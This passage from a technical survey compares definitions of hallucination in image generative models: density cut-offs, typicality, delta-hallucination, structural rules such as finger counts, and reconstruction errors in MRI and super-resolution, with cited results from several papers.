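Suppose that each of the 49,152 numbers in a small colour picture is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey. The picture with the highest probability density is a uniform grey square, with about 10¹⁰⁶⁷³ times the density of a typical draw. But a draw will look like television static, because there are so many more static pictures than pictures close to the grey square that static has practically all the probability.

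Nearly every draw lies about 222 standard deviations from the centre, roughly the square root of 49,152. Every draw would therefore count as a hallucination under the six-sigma distance rule from the toy case. Resetting the cut-off so that 95% of draws pass gives a ball with a radius of 222.9 standard deviations. This ball still contains the grey square, which the distribution never produces in practice.

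A typical set excludes it. A single sample *x* is typical if its log density is close to the average log density of draws from the distribution:

|log *q*(*x*) + *H*| ≤ ε

Here *H* is the entropy, which is minus the average log density, and ε is a tolerance. The rule rejects samples whose density is too high or too low. If ε is set so that 95% of draws pass, the typical pictures form a thin shell between about 220.3 and 223.1 standard deviations from the centre. For a single bell curve in one dimension, a typicality rule that passes 95% of draws includes the centre and is the same as a density cut-off, so the one-dimensional example does not show the problem.

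Diffusion models behave much like the grey-square example. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered partly noisy pictures towards clean pictures of very high density under the model. High starting noise gave blank images, moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, and low noise gave blurry pictures. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling never returned pictures with such high densities. Blurring a picture raised its likelihood, which in this literature means the density a model assigns to it. On a dataset of faces, they found a 97% correlation between likelihood and the amount of information in the image.

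These densities are the models' estimates, and the true data density might behave differently. Still, the result counts against using low likelihood to detect malformed hands. If likelihood mostly reflects how much detail a picture contains, a hand with a missing finger could score higher than a normal one, because plain white background has replaced the finger's skin.

Typicality would catch the blank images and perhaps the cartoons, but it uses density, so it also depends on the coordinates. In coordinates where every point has density 1, every point is typical. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that different notions of typicality can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary. Typicality could also miss a six-fingered hand, which may well have about as much detail as a five-fingered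 one, in which case its log density could be typical.

### Likelihoods of foreign data

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so applying the low-probability definition to them requires an estimate. Researchers have tested such estimates mainly on foreign data, meaning pictures from a different dataset. According to *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained to estimate density sometimes assign higher likelihoods to foreign pictures than to pictures like the training data, contrary to human intuition. In the standard example, models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, fail to identify photographs of house numbers as foreign.

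Researchers disagree about whether estimation error explains these failures. One paper that Le Lan and Dinh discuss assumes that the two datasets have separate supports. The true density of one dataset is then zero on the other, so a high likelihood there must be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh reply correctly that even slight Gaussian noise makes the supports overlap, but this doesn't settle the matter because the density in the overlap could be extremely small. Their coordinate argument shows that a perfect model wouldn't guarantee success, but it doesn't rule out estimation error as the cause of these particular failures.

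People want to know whether a sample is foreign. Li and colleagues argue that this probability depends on how likely the sample is under the foreign distribution relative to the familiar one, a ratio that can't be determined from the familiar density alone. In their example, familiar numbers come from a bell curve centred at 0 and foreign ones from a bell curve centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar numbers, a number is more suspicious the farther it is from 0 in either direction, which gives an ROC AUC of 0.86. Under a terrible model, centred far to the left, larger numbers are more suspicious, which gives 0.92, the best possible result for these two distributions.

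Their experiments show the same tension. When they fitted a mixture of bell curves to a neural network's internal features of photographs and then deliberately worsened the fit, detection of foreign pictures steadily improved. Among density models of different sizes trained on faces, those that assigned higher likelihoods to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures. A Diffusion Transformer, a modern type of diffusion model, also failed badly when they used its training loss as the detection score.

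Work from 2026 still treats the problem as unsolved. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* tries to widen the likelihood gap between familiar and unfamiliar data by manipulating entropy. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several earlier corrections, including likelihood ratios and adjustments for image complexity, and argues that they all reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood. Its method keeps the likelihoods from many parts of a model but judges a whole batch of samples at once, so it is of limited use for deciding whether one particular hand is a hallucination.

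Hallucinations pose a further problem because, unlike foreign data, they come from the generator itself. If 30% of a generator's hands have the wrong number of fingers, it gives such hands 30% of the probability it gives to all hands. Its density may be too high where the data's density is low, so using that density to identify improbable samples is partly circular. A second model, trained separately, might help, but it could easily make similar mistakes.

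### Fixing the share of probability

One fix is to set a share of the probability instead of a density cut-off. The user chooses a share, say 95%, and finds the smallest region that contains that much of the data distribution. Any sample outside this region counts as a hallucination.

The definition needs the word "smallest" because infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution. Removing both tails of a bell curve, only the right tail, or a narrow slice from the middle can each leave 95%. The smallest region consists of the points with the highest density. Any other region with the same probability replaces some of these points with less dense ones, so it needs more volume. In the three-mode mixture, the smallest 95% region consists of three intervals, each extending 0.098 to either side of a centre. The density at their edges is 0.39.

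The resulting rule is still a density cut-off, but its number is easier to interpret. If the user chooses 95%, a perfect sampler has a hallucination rate of 5%, which comes from that choice and not from a fault in the model. Expressing the cut-off as a share of probability also makes rules comparable across dimensions. A three-sigma rule in one dimension leaves out 0.27% of the probability, and a two-dimensional rule needs a radius of 3.4 standard deviations to leave out the same share. For a six-sigma rule, the equivalent radius is 6.3.

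The other difficulties remain. If the third mode holds 1% of the probability, the smallest region excludes it completely for any share up to about 98.5%. In a high-dimensional bell curve, the region includes the uniform grey square. A change of coordinates preserves probability but not volume, so the smallest region on one scale may not be the smallest on another. On the scale where the toy numbers are spread evenly, every region that holds 95% of the probability has the same size, so none is the smallest. Estimating such a region from a finite training set is another problem.

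### Delta-hallucination

*Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) proposes a definition that handles rare modes better. Its introduction describes a δ-hallucination (delta-hallucination) by distance, as an output that lies outside a δ-neighbourhood of every plausible outcome. If the plausible outcomes in the toy case are 1, 2 and 3 and δ is 0.3, this is the same as the six-sigma rule. The neighbourhood around a rare mode is as large as the one around a common mode.

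Their formal definition, however, uses density. It assumes a hidden variable with several possible states, such as the kind of animal in a picture. Each state *i* has its own density *f*ᵢ, and an output *a* is a δ-hallucination if

*f*ᵢ(*a*) ≤ δ for every state *i*

An output needs to fit only one state well. Liu and colleagues prefer a picture that fits "cat" very well and "dog" poorly to one that fits both moderately well, because the second may be a blend of the two.

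This version also avoids labelling good samples from rare modes as hallucinations, because *f*ᵢ is the density of outputs within a state and doesn't depend on how often the state occurs. In the toy mixture, each mode has a peak density of about 8 on its own, whether its share of the probability is a third or 1%. The data density is a weighted average of the state densities, so every δ-hallucination also has a data density of at most δ. However, a sample with a data density of at most δ isn't always a δ-hallucination. It can be a good sample from a rare mode, which an ordinary cut-off would reject.

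But someone has to supply the states, and the formal version still depends on the units. With δ = 0.1, a toy sample counts as a hallucination if it is more than about three standard deviations from every centre. If the same numbers are recorded in hundredths, each mode's peak density falls to 0.08, and every output counts as a hallucination. The distance version has a similar weakness, since harmless grain and an extra shape can fall on the same side of a fixed distance.

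Liu and colleagues use the definition to argue that a model can hallucinate even if it minimizes its error perfectly. Suppose the valid answers are near 1 or near 2, with equal probability, and the model must give a single answer. The average, 1.5, has the smallest expected squared error, about 0.25, compared with about 0.50 for an answer of 2. The model therefore minimizes its error by giving an answer that is almost never right but is always within about 0.5 of the right one.

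They prove that infinitely many distributions have this property, and that answers close enough to the best one can also be hallucinations. If the model's answer can change only gradually with its input, a small hint about the hidden state may not help, because it may not move the answer far enough from the middle. They also derive a lower bound on the probability of hallucination, assuming that the average answers for the different states vary independently around a common value.

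The existence result doesn't mean that the average is always a bad answer. With three equal modes at 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2, which is valid. More importantly, the argument applies to a model that must give one best answer, while an image generator draws samples. A perfect sampler for the two-mode case would return numbers near 1 and numbers near 2 about equally often, and almost never 1.5. Liu and colleagues say that their results extend to cross-entropy, a training loss that is minimised by the true distribution. It is harder to see how the argument works there, since draws from the true distribution are seldom implausible.

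Diffusion models fall between the two cases. The prediction at each step is an average of the kind Liu and colleagues describe, but the sampler uses it only to decide where to move next, and with the exact score the finished samples land in the modes. The argument applies fully only if the model generates an image in a single step from pure noise. The best prediction is then the average of the entire data distribution, and the model returns that average as the finished image.

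## Hallucination as a broken structural rule

Under the structural definition, a hallucination is a sample that looks realistic but breaks a structural rule that the training data follow. For example, anyone can tell that a six-fingered hand is wrong by counting its fingers, without estimating a probability density.

The definition picks out the errors that people care about, and a person or a program can check for them directly. It also avoids several problems with densities and distances. Heavy grain or a different brightness scale doesn't change the number of squares in a picture, and a hand in a rare pose passes as long as it has five fingers.

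Such checks can work even when there are far too many valid images to estimate how probable each one is. Bhosale and colleagues demonstrate this with a dataset of chessboard pictures, for which they put the number of valid positions at about 10⁴⁴. Their program reads the position off each generated board by comparing it with standard pictures of the pieces, and a chess library then checks whether the position is legal. Checking 100 boards takes about 2.5 seconds.

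A sample can lie outside the training data without breaking a structural rule. Wichitwechkarn, Fox and Choudhary (2025) draw this distinction in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models*, which covers models that fill in missing measurements. In their example, each training item has three numbers. The first two lie between 0 and 10, and the third is their sum. The triple 21, 22, 43 is far outside the data but obeys the rule, while 1, 2, 7 breaks it. If all the data obey a rule, anything that breaks it must lie outside the data. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues consider breaking a rule more important than lying outside the data, because many useful questions concern conditions that the training data never covered.

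### Counting hallucinations

Fu and colleagues give the structural view a formal definition for one kind of rule. Let *N*(*c*) be the number of objects of category *c* in a generated picture, and let *S*(*c*) be the set of counts that the training data allow. The picture is a counting hallucination if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its quality is good enough for someone to count the objects.
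- *N*(*c*) is not in *S*(*c*) for at least one category, or the picture contains no objects at all.

For hands, the only category is "finger" and the only allowed count is 5. For pictures with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, each category allows 0 or 1. An empty picture would satisfy all three limits, so the definition needs the separate clause about having no objects.

The quality condition excludes hands that are badly blurred or have cracked, floating or severely deformed fingers, which Fu and colleagues call non-counting failures. These would be hallucinations under the support definition, since no training photograph looks like that. The counting definition leaves them out because they may have no correct finger count to compare with the rule, for example when two fingers melt into each other. A blurred hand is also a more obvious failure than a sharp hand with six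 fingers, which can pass for a photograph at a glance.

Fu and colleagues built three datasets:

- ToyShape has 30,000 pictures of white triangles, squares and pentagons that cover equal areas and never overlap.
- SimObject has 30,000 computer-rendered pictures of a mug, an apple and a clock on a wooden table, with at most one of each and ten versions of each object.
- RealHand has 5,050 photographs of hands, seen from the front or back, with exactly five fingers.

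They trained a diffusion model on each dataset and used other networks to count the objects in the generated pictures. For hands, a classifier first removed pictures that were unfit for counting. They skipped this step for the two synthetic datasets, where such pictures are rare.

They also varied the solver, the numerical method that turns noise into a picture. The first-order solver is equivalent to DDIM, and the second-order solver approximates the same path more closely at each step. Neither adds fresh noise, but the 1,000-step method, DDPM, does. The table gives each failure as a percentage of all generated pictures.

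| Sampling method | ToyShape, wrong count | SimObject, wrong count | Hands, wrong count | Hands, unfit for counting | Hands, either failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, 25 steps | 3.47 | 9.95 | 12.95 | 18.06 | 31.01 |
| First-order, 50 steps | 2.79 | 9.27 | 13.85 | 12.51 | 26.36 |
| First-order, 100 steps | 2.32 | 8.90 | 14.55 | 10.63 | 25.19 |
| Second-order, 25 steps | 3.81 | 8.19 | 14.48 | 9.33 | 23.82 |
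| Second-order, 50 steps | 2.86 | 7.95 | 15.99 | 7.22 | 23.21 |
| Second-order, 100 steps | 2.24 | 7.89 | 15.43 | 8.94 | 24.38 |
| DDPM, 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 4.99 | 10.75 | 2.39 | 13.14 |

More solver steps reduced counting errors on the synthetic pictures but mostly increased them on hands. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies in complex pictures. A simpler explanation for much of the increase is that extra steps leave fewer hands too blurred to count, so more hands can qualify as counting hallucinations. Among countable hands, the first-order solver's error rate was 15.8% at 25 steps and 16.3% at 100, almost no change. The second-order solver's rate rose from 16.0% at 25 steps to 17.2% at 50, so the drop in blurred hands doesn't explain the whole increase.

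The first-order solver shows the opposite trend under the support definition, which also counts blurred hands as hallucinations. Its rate fell from 31% at 25 steps to 25% at 100. Whether extra steps reduce hallucinations on hands therefore depends on the definition. DDPM had the lowest rate under both definitions.

### FID and the hallucination rate

Researchers usually judge image generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated pictures. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. FID could stand in for the hallucination rate if wrong counts made the generated set's features less like the real set's.

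FID doesn't reliably track counting errors. In the published figures for the six solver settings on hands, FID has a correlation of more than 0.99 with the share of hands unfit for counting, but about −0.9 with the share of wrong counts, so settings with better FIDs tended to have more counting errors. Some of this negative correlation comes from the same eligibility effect, and six settings of one model are not much evidence. But Fu and colleagues also found that the correlation between FID and counting errors changed sign from one dataset to another, while the correlation between FID and non-counting failures was above 0.88 on every dataset.

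Even the link between FID and blurred hands may not hold when the model changes. Fu and colleagues trained a second model to generate each hand picture together with a mask, a simple outline map of the hand. With 25 first-order steps, hands unfit for counting fell from 18.1% to 2.9% and wrong counts from 13.0% to 11.4%, but FID got worse, rising from 29.9 to 37.7.

Other attempts to reduce hallucinations have produced every combination of results. The table includes Adaptive Attention Modulation, a correction method that adjusts the network's attention during generation. Sobieski and colleagues tested it against their own method. FIDs are comparable only within a row.

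| Change to the model or sampler | FID | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training with masks, hands, 50 second-order steps (Fu and colleagues) | 23.4 → 32.1 | 16.0% → 9.7% |
| Intrinsic Quenching, hands (Sobieski and colleagues) | 16.3 → 16.6 | 29.3% → 9.0% |
| Score-sharpening penalty, chessboards (Bhosale and colleagues) | 29.2 → 34.7 | 11.7% → 9.3% |
| Intrinsic Quenching, Simple Shapes (Sobieski and colleagues) | 27.5 → 23.3 | 25.8% → 9.4% |
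| Adaptive Attention Modulation, Simple Shapes (Sobieski and colleagues) | 27.5 → 27.2 | 25.8% → 55.5% |

Sobieski and colleagues suggest that FID improved with Intrinsic Quenching on Simple Shapes because extra shapes are outliers that inflate the score. That may be right, but the bottom row shows that the hallucination rate on the same dataset can double without making FID worse. For hands, they point to earlier findings that such networks often respond more to texture than to structure, and an extra finger has normal skin texture.

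Diversity scores can be misleading in the same way, because varying the number of fingers makes a set of hands more diverse. Intrinsic Quenching slightly lowered two diversity scores on hands, but the difference from ordinary sampling almost disappeared when Sobieski and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the valid hands.

### Structural hallucination without a formula

Sobieski and colleagues use a looser notion than one based on a count. They describe structural hallucinations as samples, such as six-fingered hands and faces with misaligned eyes, that match the statistical properties of the training data but break its underlying structural rules. They take the term from *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion* (2024), which leaves hallucinations of colour and texture to future work.

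Taken literally, the description contradicts itself, because the number of fingers is also a statistical property. Generated hands that matched the training hands in every statistical respect would all have five fingers. The description makes more sense if "statistical properties" means simpler ones, such as colours, textures and the look of small patches.

Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that structural hallucinations have no formal definition and that identifying them depends strictly on human perception. Relying on perception lets them study faces and animals, for which nobody has a complete list of rules, and an annotator can spot a malformed finger that counting fingers would miss. However, the rule is unwritten and depends on the annotators' judgment. Sobieski and colleagues report that people generally agree about structural failures but that disagreements are still common.

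### Nonsense text

Another kind of rule concerns how symbols fit together. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines text hallucination as generating correct individual symbols in a nonsensical arrangement. For example, the letters on a road sign might all be clear but spell nothing.

Their simplest test uses pictures of 8 or 16 brackets in which the number of left brackets and the number of right brackets are both even. Half of all possible rows obey this rule. They trained a model on half of the valid rows of 8, and another on 5% of the valid rows of 16. A text-reading program then helped to sort the generated pictures into four groups:

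- Invalid pictures have symbols too fuzzy to read.
- Hallucinations have clear symbols but break the rule.
- Copies obey the rule and appear in the training set.
- Extrapolations obey the rule and don't appear in the training set.

Unreadable pictures form a separate group, as the blurred hands did. The models soon learned to draw clear brackets, but about half of their rows broke the rule, the rate expected from random guessing. With 8 brackets, the model eventually memorized its training set but still broke the rule a quarter of the time. With 16, it kept breaking the rule about half the time until training ended.

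Lu and colleagues trace the errors to what they call local generation bias. When the network removes noise from one symbol, it relies mostly on that symbol's own part of the picture. To measure this, they calculate how strongly the network's output for a region depends on each part of the input, and what share of that dependence comes from the region itself. A share of 1 means that the output for a region depends on no other part of the input.

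This tendency is hard to remove through training because any two brackets in a valid row are statistically independent. One bracket doesn't help predict another, and the pattern appears only in the whole row. Lu and colleagues prove that, under rules like this, early training pushes the share towards 1 in a small two-layer network. A network that draws each bracket separately will satisfy the rule only half the time.

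Like the repeated squares in Simple Shapes, these clear brackets can't be a pixel-by-pixel blend of valid pictures, so they don't fit the formula for mode interpolation. The structural definition therefore covers errors that probably have different causes. This is useful for counting failures, but it makes a single explanation or remedy less likely.

In another experiment, each training picture contained four handwritten digits, and the top two added up to the same number as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 satisfy this rule. Lu and colleagues withheld 200 of these and trained on the other 470. The rule held in 20.6% of the pictures generated by one type of network, a U-Net, and in about 90% of those generated by another, a Diffusion Transformer.

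The transformer had mostly memorized the valid combinations in the training set, so its low hallucination rate does not show that it had learned to add. Fewer than 0.5% of either network's pictures showed a valid combination that had been withheld from training, whereas choosing four digits at random would produce one 2% of the time.

Real text follows looser rules, but Lu and colleagues saw the same progression with 1,000 common English words and 1,000 common Chinese characters. The models first produced fuzzy symbols, then nonsensical combinations of letters or character parts, and finally copies. The rule is less clear here. Suppose "cart" isn't among the 1,000 words and the model spells it correctly. This is a hallucination if the rule is "a word on the list", and an extrapolation if the rule is "an English word".

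### Who chooses the rule

*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* uses two datasets of shapes with opposite rules. In one, every picture has one to three copies of a single shape, so two squares are allowed and a square with a triangle is a hallucination. In the other, pictures can mix shapes but can't repeat them, so a square with a triangle is allowed and two squares are a hallucination. The structural definition is consistent with both results because it refers to the rules of a particular dataset.

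Different rules for the same data are more worrying. Sobieski and colleagues, who made their Simple Shapes pictures with code by Aithal and colleagues, define a hallucination as a picture with a shape in the wrong column or with more than three shapes. A picture with only two squares, both in the middle column, would pass that rule, even though the code never draws two squares and Aithal and colleagues count every repeated shape as a hallucination. With synthetic data, at least, anyone can settle such a disagreement by reading the program that made the pictures.

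Photographs come without such a program, and any finite set of them is consistent with countless rules. If nobody in a collection of hand photographs has a tattoo, then "no tattoos" fits the data as well as "five fingers" does. People prefer the rule about fingers because they already know how many fingers a hand normally has. *Dynamic Guidance* similarly distinguishes blends that add welcome variety, such as a skin tone between two others, from blends that would be errors, such as a mix of two finger positions that may produce an extra finger. The user chooses the categories whose blends would be errors.

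The structural definition therefore needs human judgement, but so does a density cut-off. Readers can easily understand a rule such as "exactly five fingers" and disagree with it, whereas they would find it much harder to judge whether the cut-off ε should be 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹. A structural rule is most convincing when researchers write it down before they look at the generated pictures.

### People with six fingers

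Some people are born with six fingers on a hand, so the rule that every hand has five fingers is false of people in general. Fu and colleagues' formal definition avoids this problem because its rule is about RealHand, where every hand has five. Under this definition, a model trained on RealHand would be hallucinating even if it produced an accurate picture of a real six-fingered hand. The position is consistent, but it fits poorly with their informal description of hallucinations as conflicts with real-world knowledge.

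The rule is harder to apply when the training data isn't public. Fu and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, with ten prompts for pictures of hands. Because they couldn't check its training pictures, they counted only hands with six or more fingers as hallucinations. They reason that ordinary photographs often hide a finger but are highly unlikely to show six. This narrower rule misses every hand that lacks a finger. It also depends on a judgement about probability, which makes it similar to the low-probability definition.

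Suppose that one training hand in 1,000 had six fingers. A strict rule would then have to allow both five and six. If a model gave 15% of its hands a sixth finger, its hallucination rate under that rule would be zero, although it produced such hands 150 times as often as they appeared in the training data. Comparing the two frequencies would show that about 149 of every 150 six-fingered hands were surplus, but not which ones.

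### Errors that no rule covers

Fu and colleagues' procedure counts fingers, so it treats a hand with two thumbs and three other fingers as valid, along with a hand that has five fingers and no thumb. They found both among their generated hands. *Dynamic Guidance* labels both as hallucinations. It describes the hand with two thumbs as a blend of a left hand and a right hand, but says the missing thumb has no such explanation.

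An added rule of "exactly one thumb" would still miss hands with fingers in the wrong order, an extra joint or a nail on the wrong side. Even counting fingers requires deciding what a finger is. Fu and colleagues, for example, count four fingers on hands that seem to have five, one of them incomplete.

A short list of rules can still be useful if the claim is equally narrow. If the counter is accurate, the share of hands with the wrong number of fingers is a lower bound on the share with any structural error. It is misleading to treat that share as the full hallucination rate, or to assume that a method that corrects the number of fingers also corrects the rest of the hand.

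For varied photographs, even a short list of structural rules is hard to write. *Dynamic Guidance* describes hallucinations in large image collections as "nearly impossible to precisely define, let alone detect". On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it therefore uses substitutes, including precision, which is the share of generated pictures that fall inside the estimated support of the real ones. Bhosale and colleagues also use precision on ImageNet, so both papers return to the support definition where they have no such rules. They estimate the support from features of image-recognition networks, the same kind that FID uses.

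## Hallucination as conflict with an input or measurement

A brain scan that shows a tumour the patient doesn't have is a dangerous error. Yet it breaks no structural rule, because many real brains have tumours, and it may lie well inside the support of the data distribution and have an ordinary density. People who work on image reconstruction therefore define hallucination relative to an input, as content that the input doesn't warrant. The input may be a scanner's measurement, a prompt or the preceding frames of a video.

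*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) produced such errors on purpose, using models trained to turn one kind of MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1). One model, CycleGAN, was trained without paired scans of the same brain. Its training objective favoured T1 scans that looked as if they came from a given T1 collection. The model removed tumours when that collection held only healthy brains, and added tumours to healthy brains when it held only brains with tumours. In both cases the output roughly met the requirement of the support definition, because it resembled the scans in the collection.

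*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a less contrived case, from a clinical study of a deep-learning method for faster MRI. The method gave good or fair image quality in 94.5% of sequences, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated ones. In two patients, some of these artefacts could have been mistaken for abnormalities in the temporal lobes, but other scans confirmed that there were no lesions.

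*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* distinguishes two types of hallucination. Type I hallucinations are visible artefacts that a viewer can often spot in the output alone. Type II hallucinations, which would usually include an invented tumour, are plausible details that a viewer can identify only by comparing the output with the true image.

### What the scanner can't detect

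Many scanners are approximately linear, which means that

*y* = *Ax* + noise

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *A* describes the scanner and *y* is the list of measurements. If there are fewer measurements than pixels, different images can produce the same *y*.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, left and right. Each is 0 or 1, and a 1 marks a lesion. The scanner measures only their sum. If the lesion is on the left, the true picture is (1, 0) and *y* is 1. This picture can be split into two parts:

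(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

The first part accounts for the whole measurement. The second adds up to zero, so it doesn't affect *y*. It belongs to the null space, the set of patterns the scanner can't detect. A picture with the lesion on the right has the same measured part and the opposite null-space part.

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, used this split to give hallucination a formal definition for linear scanners. They define two hallucination maps, each the same size as the picture:

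- The measurement-space map is the measured part of the reconstruction minus the picture that direct inversion recovers from *y*. Direct inversion uses the measurement alone and leaves the null-space part at zero, so here it gives (0.5, 0.5).
- The null-space map is the null-space part of the reconstruction minus that of the true picture. It covers only pixels where the reconstruction's null-space part isn't zero.

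If the true picture is (1, 0) and there is no noise, the maps look like this:

| Reconstruction | Measurement-space map | Null-space map |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), lesion on the wrong side | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 1), a lesion on each side | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5), direct inversion | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.51, 0.49), a slight lean to the left | (0, 0) | (−0.49, 0.49) |

The measurement-space map requires only *y* and a model of the scanner, so a hospital could compute it for any patient. But a lesion on the wrong side shows up only in the null-space map, which requires the true image, and a hospital doesn't have that.

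Bhadra and colleagues wanted a method with no prior assumptions about pictures to have no hallucinations, so direct inversion gets two empty maps, even though it loses all information about the side. One awkward result is that moving the reconstruction slightly towards the truth, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.49), turns an empty null-space map into a large one.

Real scanners also detect some patterns very faintly. If a scanner shrinks a pattern to a hundredth of its strength, restoring the pattern also multiplies the noise by a hundred. Bhadra and colleagues therefore extend the null space to include patterns too faint to recover stably.

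They tested the maps on a simulated MRI scanner that skipped about two thirds of its measurements. A U-Net trained on 2,500 adult brain images had visibly fainter null-space maps on adult brains than two methods that used no training data. On children's brains, its maps looked about as bad as those of the other two methods, and it produced false structures. In one adult case, measurement noise caused all three methods to produce a false structure. It appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, as intended, because it didn't come from any method's assumptions about brains.

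*Hallucination Index* (Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) argues that some hallucinations can occur even without a null space. If a scanner records every pixel and only adds noise, every pattern is detectable, but a generative model can still invent structure while removing the noise. The measurement-space map doesn't help much here either. Direct inversion returns the noisy image, so the map shows the removed noise even when the reconstruction is perfect.

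### Scores for reconstructed images

Tivnan and colleagues' alternative, the hallucination index, compares two distributions for the same true picture. The distribution *p* describes the reconstructions that a model produces when the noisy measurement and the reconstruction are repeated many times. The distribution *q* is the true picture plus ordinary noise, at the same apparent noise level as the reconstructions. It contains no hallucinations by stipulation, since no machine learning model was involved. The index is the Hellinger distance between them:

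*H* = √(1 − ∫ √(*p* · *q*))

The index is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On simulated electron microscope images of neurons, running more denoising steps lowered the mean squared error but raised the index.

That trade-off may come partly from the reference, which gets narrower as the noise decreases. Suppose the reconstructions of one pixel are off by 0.1 on average, and *p* and *q* are normal distributions with the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the index is 0.34. If it is 0.01, the index is practically 1, although the average error is the same. For models said to produce noiseless images, the reference shrinks to a single image and the index is always 1. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the index as the share of variation due to hallucination rather than noise, but it can't rank two such models.

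The index also covers the whole image, while an invented lesion may be tiny. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead compare small patches of the output with the same patches of a fully sampled reference. Their measure, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), checks how well the two agree at each level of detail, from coarse to fine, and flags a patch if agreement drops too low at too coarse a level. They set the cut-off using known hallucinations in a few tuning images.

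They compared reconstructions of four brain scans from children. Lower numbers are supposed to be better in both columns:

| Reconstruction method | Data used | Hellinger distance | Patches flagged by sFRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inversion | nearly all | 0.264 | 1.0% |
| Direct inversion | half | 0.240 | 11.2% |
| Direct inversion | a third | 0.233 | 30.6% |
| U-Net | a third | 0.230 | 21.9% |
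| Total variation (favours smooth regions) | a third | 0.223 | 21.4% |

The Hellinger distance improves as data are removed, perhaps because the full scans keep more noise. The sFRC results make more sense, but they conflict with the hallucination maps. Direct inversion from a third of the data has no hallucinations under Bhadra and colleagues' definition but the highest rate in the table under sFRC, because Kc and colleagues also count the removal of real structure as hallucination. They warn that sFRC can flag ordinary artefacts, and recommend other measures for visible errors from linear methods.

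*Hallucination Score* (2025) takes the opposite view of blur. It concerns super-resolution, the task of producing a sharp, detailed image from a small one, and a blurry result may contain no hallucinations at all. Its definition has two parts:

- Content that couldn't plausibly be present in the small input image is a hallucination.
- Content that differs from the true image is a hallucination to the extent that people would recognize it as anomalous.

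GPT-4o, a language model that can also process images, is given the input, the output and the true image, and rates hallucination from 1 (severe) to 5 (little or none). On 276 images, each rated by 11 people, its ratings differed from the human average about as much as individual people's ratings did. The paper rejects Aithal and colleagues' definition for this task because it leaves out both human perception and the reference image. The emphasis on what people notice is sensible for a phone camera, but in a medical scan an invented detail may be dangerous because it looks normal. The paper's definition also counts changes to the meaning of a scene, but a rater would need medical knowledge to apply that to a scan.

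Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, break each image into local patterns at different scales and calibrate a margin of error around each predicted value so that the true value usually falls within it. The score is the average distance by which the true values fall outside their margins, up to a cap. An error of 5 with a margin of 6 adds nothing, while an error of 2 with a margin of 1 adds 1. The score is closer to a measure of overconfidence than of falsity, because a model can be badly wrong and still score well if its margins are wide.

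### What a prompt leaves open

A text prompt constrains an image much less than a scan does. Prompt-alignment scores measure whether the requested objects, attributes and relations appear. If the prompt is "a bowl of apples" and the image also contains oranges, the score can still be perfect because nothing requested is missing.

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, propose defining hallucination as what the model adds beyond the prompt. Oranges that the prompt didn't request are an object hallucination. It is an attribute hallucination if "a doctor" always produces a man, and a relation hallucination if "a man and a dog" always produces a man walking the dog on a leash. In their terms, alignment gives a lower bound on performance and hallucination an upper bound. They treat a failure to draw what the prompt requests as misalignment, so a blue car drawn for "a red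 car" is not a hallucination for them, although it is for Zheng and colleagues.

Taken literally, this definition makes nearly every picture a hallucination. A horse has to be some colour, so if the prompt doesn't mention one, any colour is an addition. But many of the paper's examples depend on words like "always" and "consistently", which suggests a better reading, that hallucination is often a property of a model's whole output for a prompt. One picture of a male doctor isn't an error, but a hundred male doctors in a hundred pictures would be strong evidence of bias. On this reading, nobody can identify such hallucinations from a single picture. The proposal is a short position paper without experiments, and it doesn't settle which reading is right.

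### Predicted frames and the simulator

A world model predicts the next frames of a scene from earlier frames and an agent's actions. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, define a hallucination as output that is fluent and visually plausible but decoupled from reality. They describe three types:

- In perceptual hallucination, the model misrepresents a frame before it predicts anything, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a familiar one.
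- In action-marginalized hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the agent's actions.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens, such as a ball in Pong teleporting back into play after a point.

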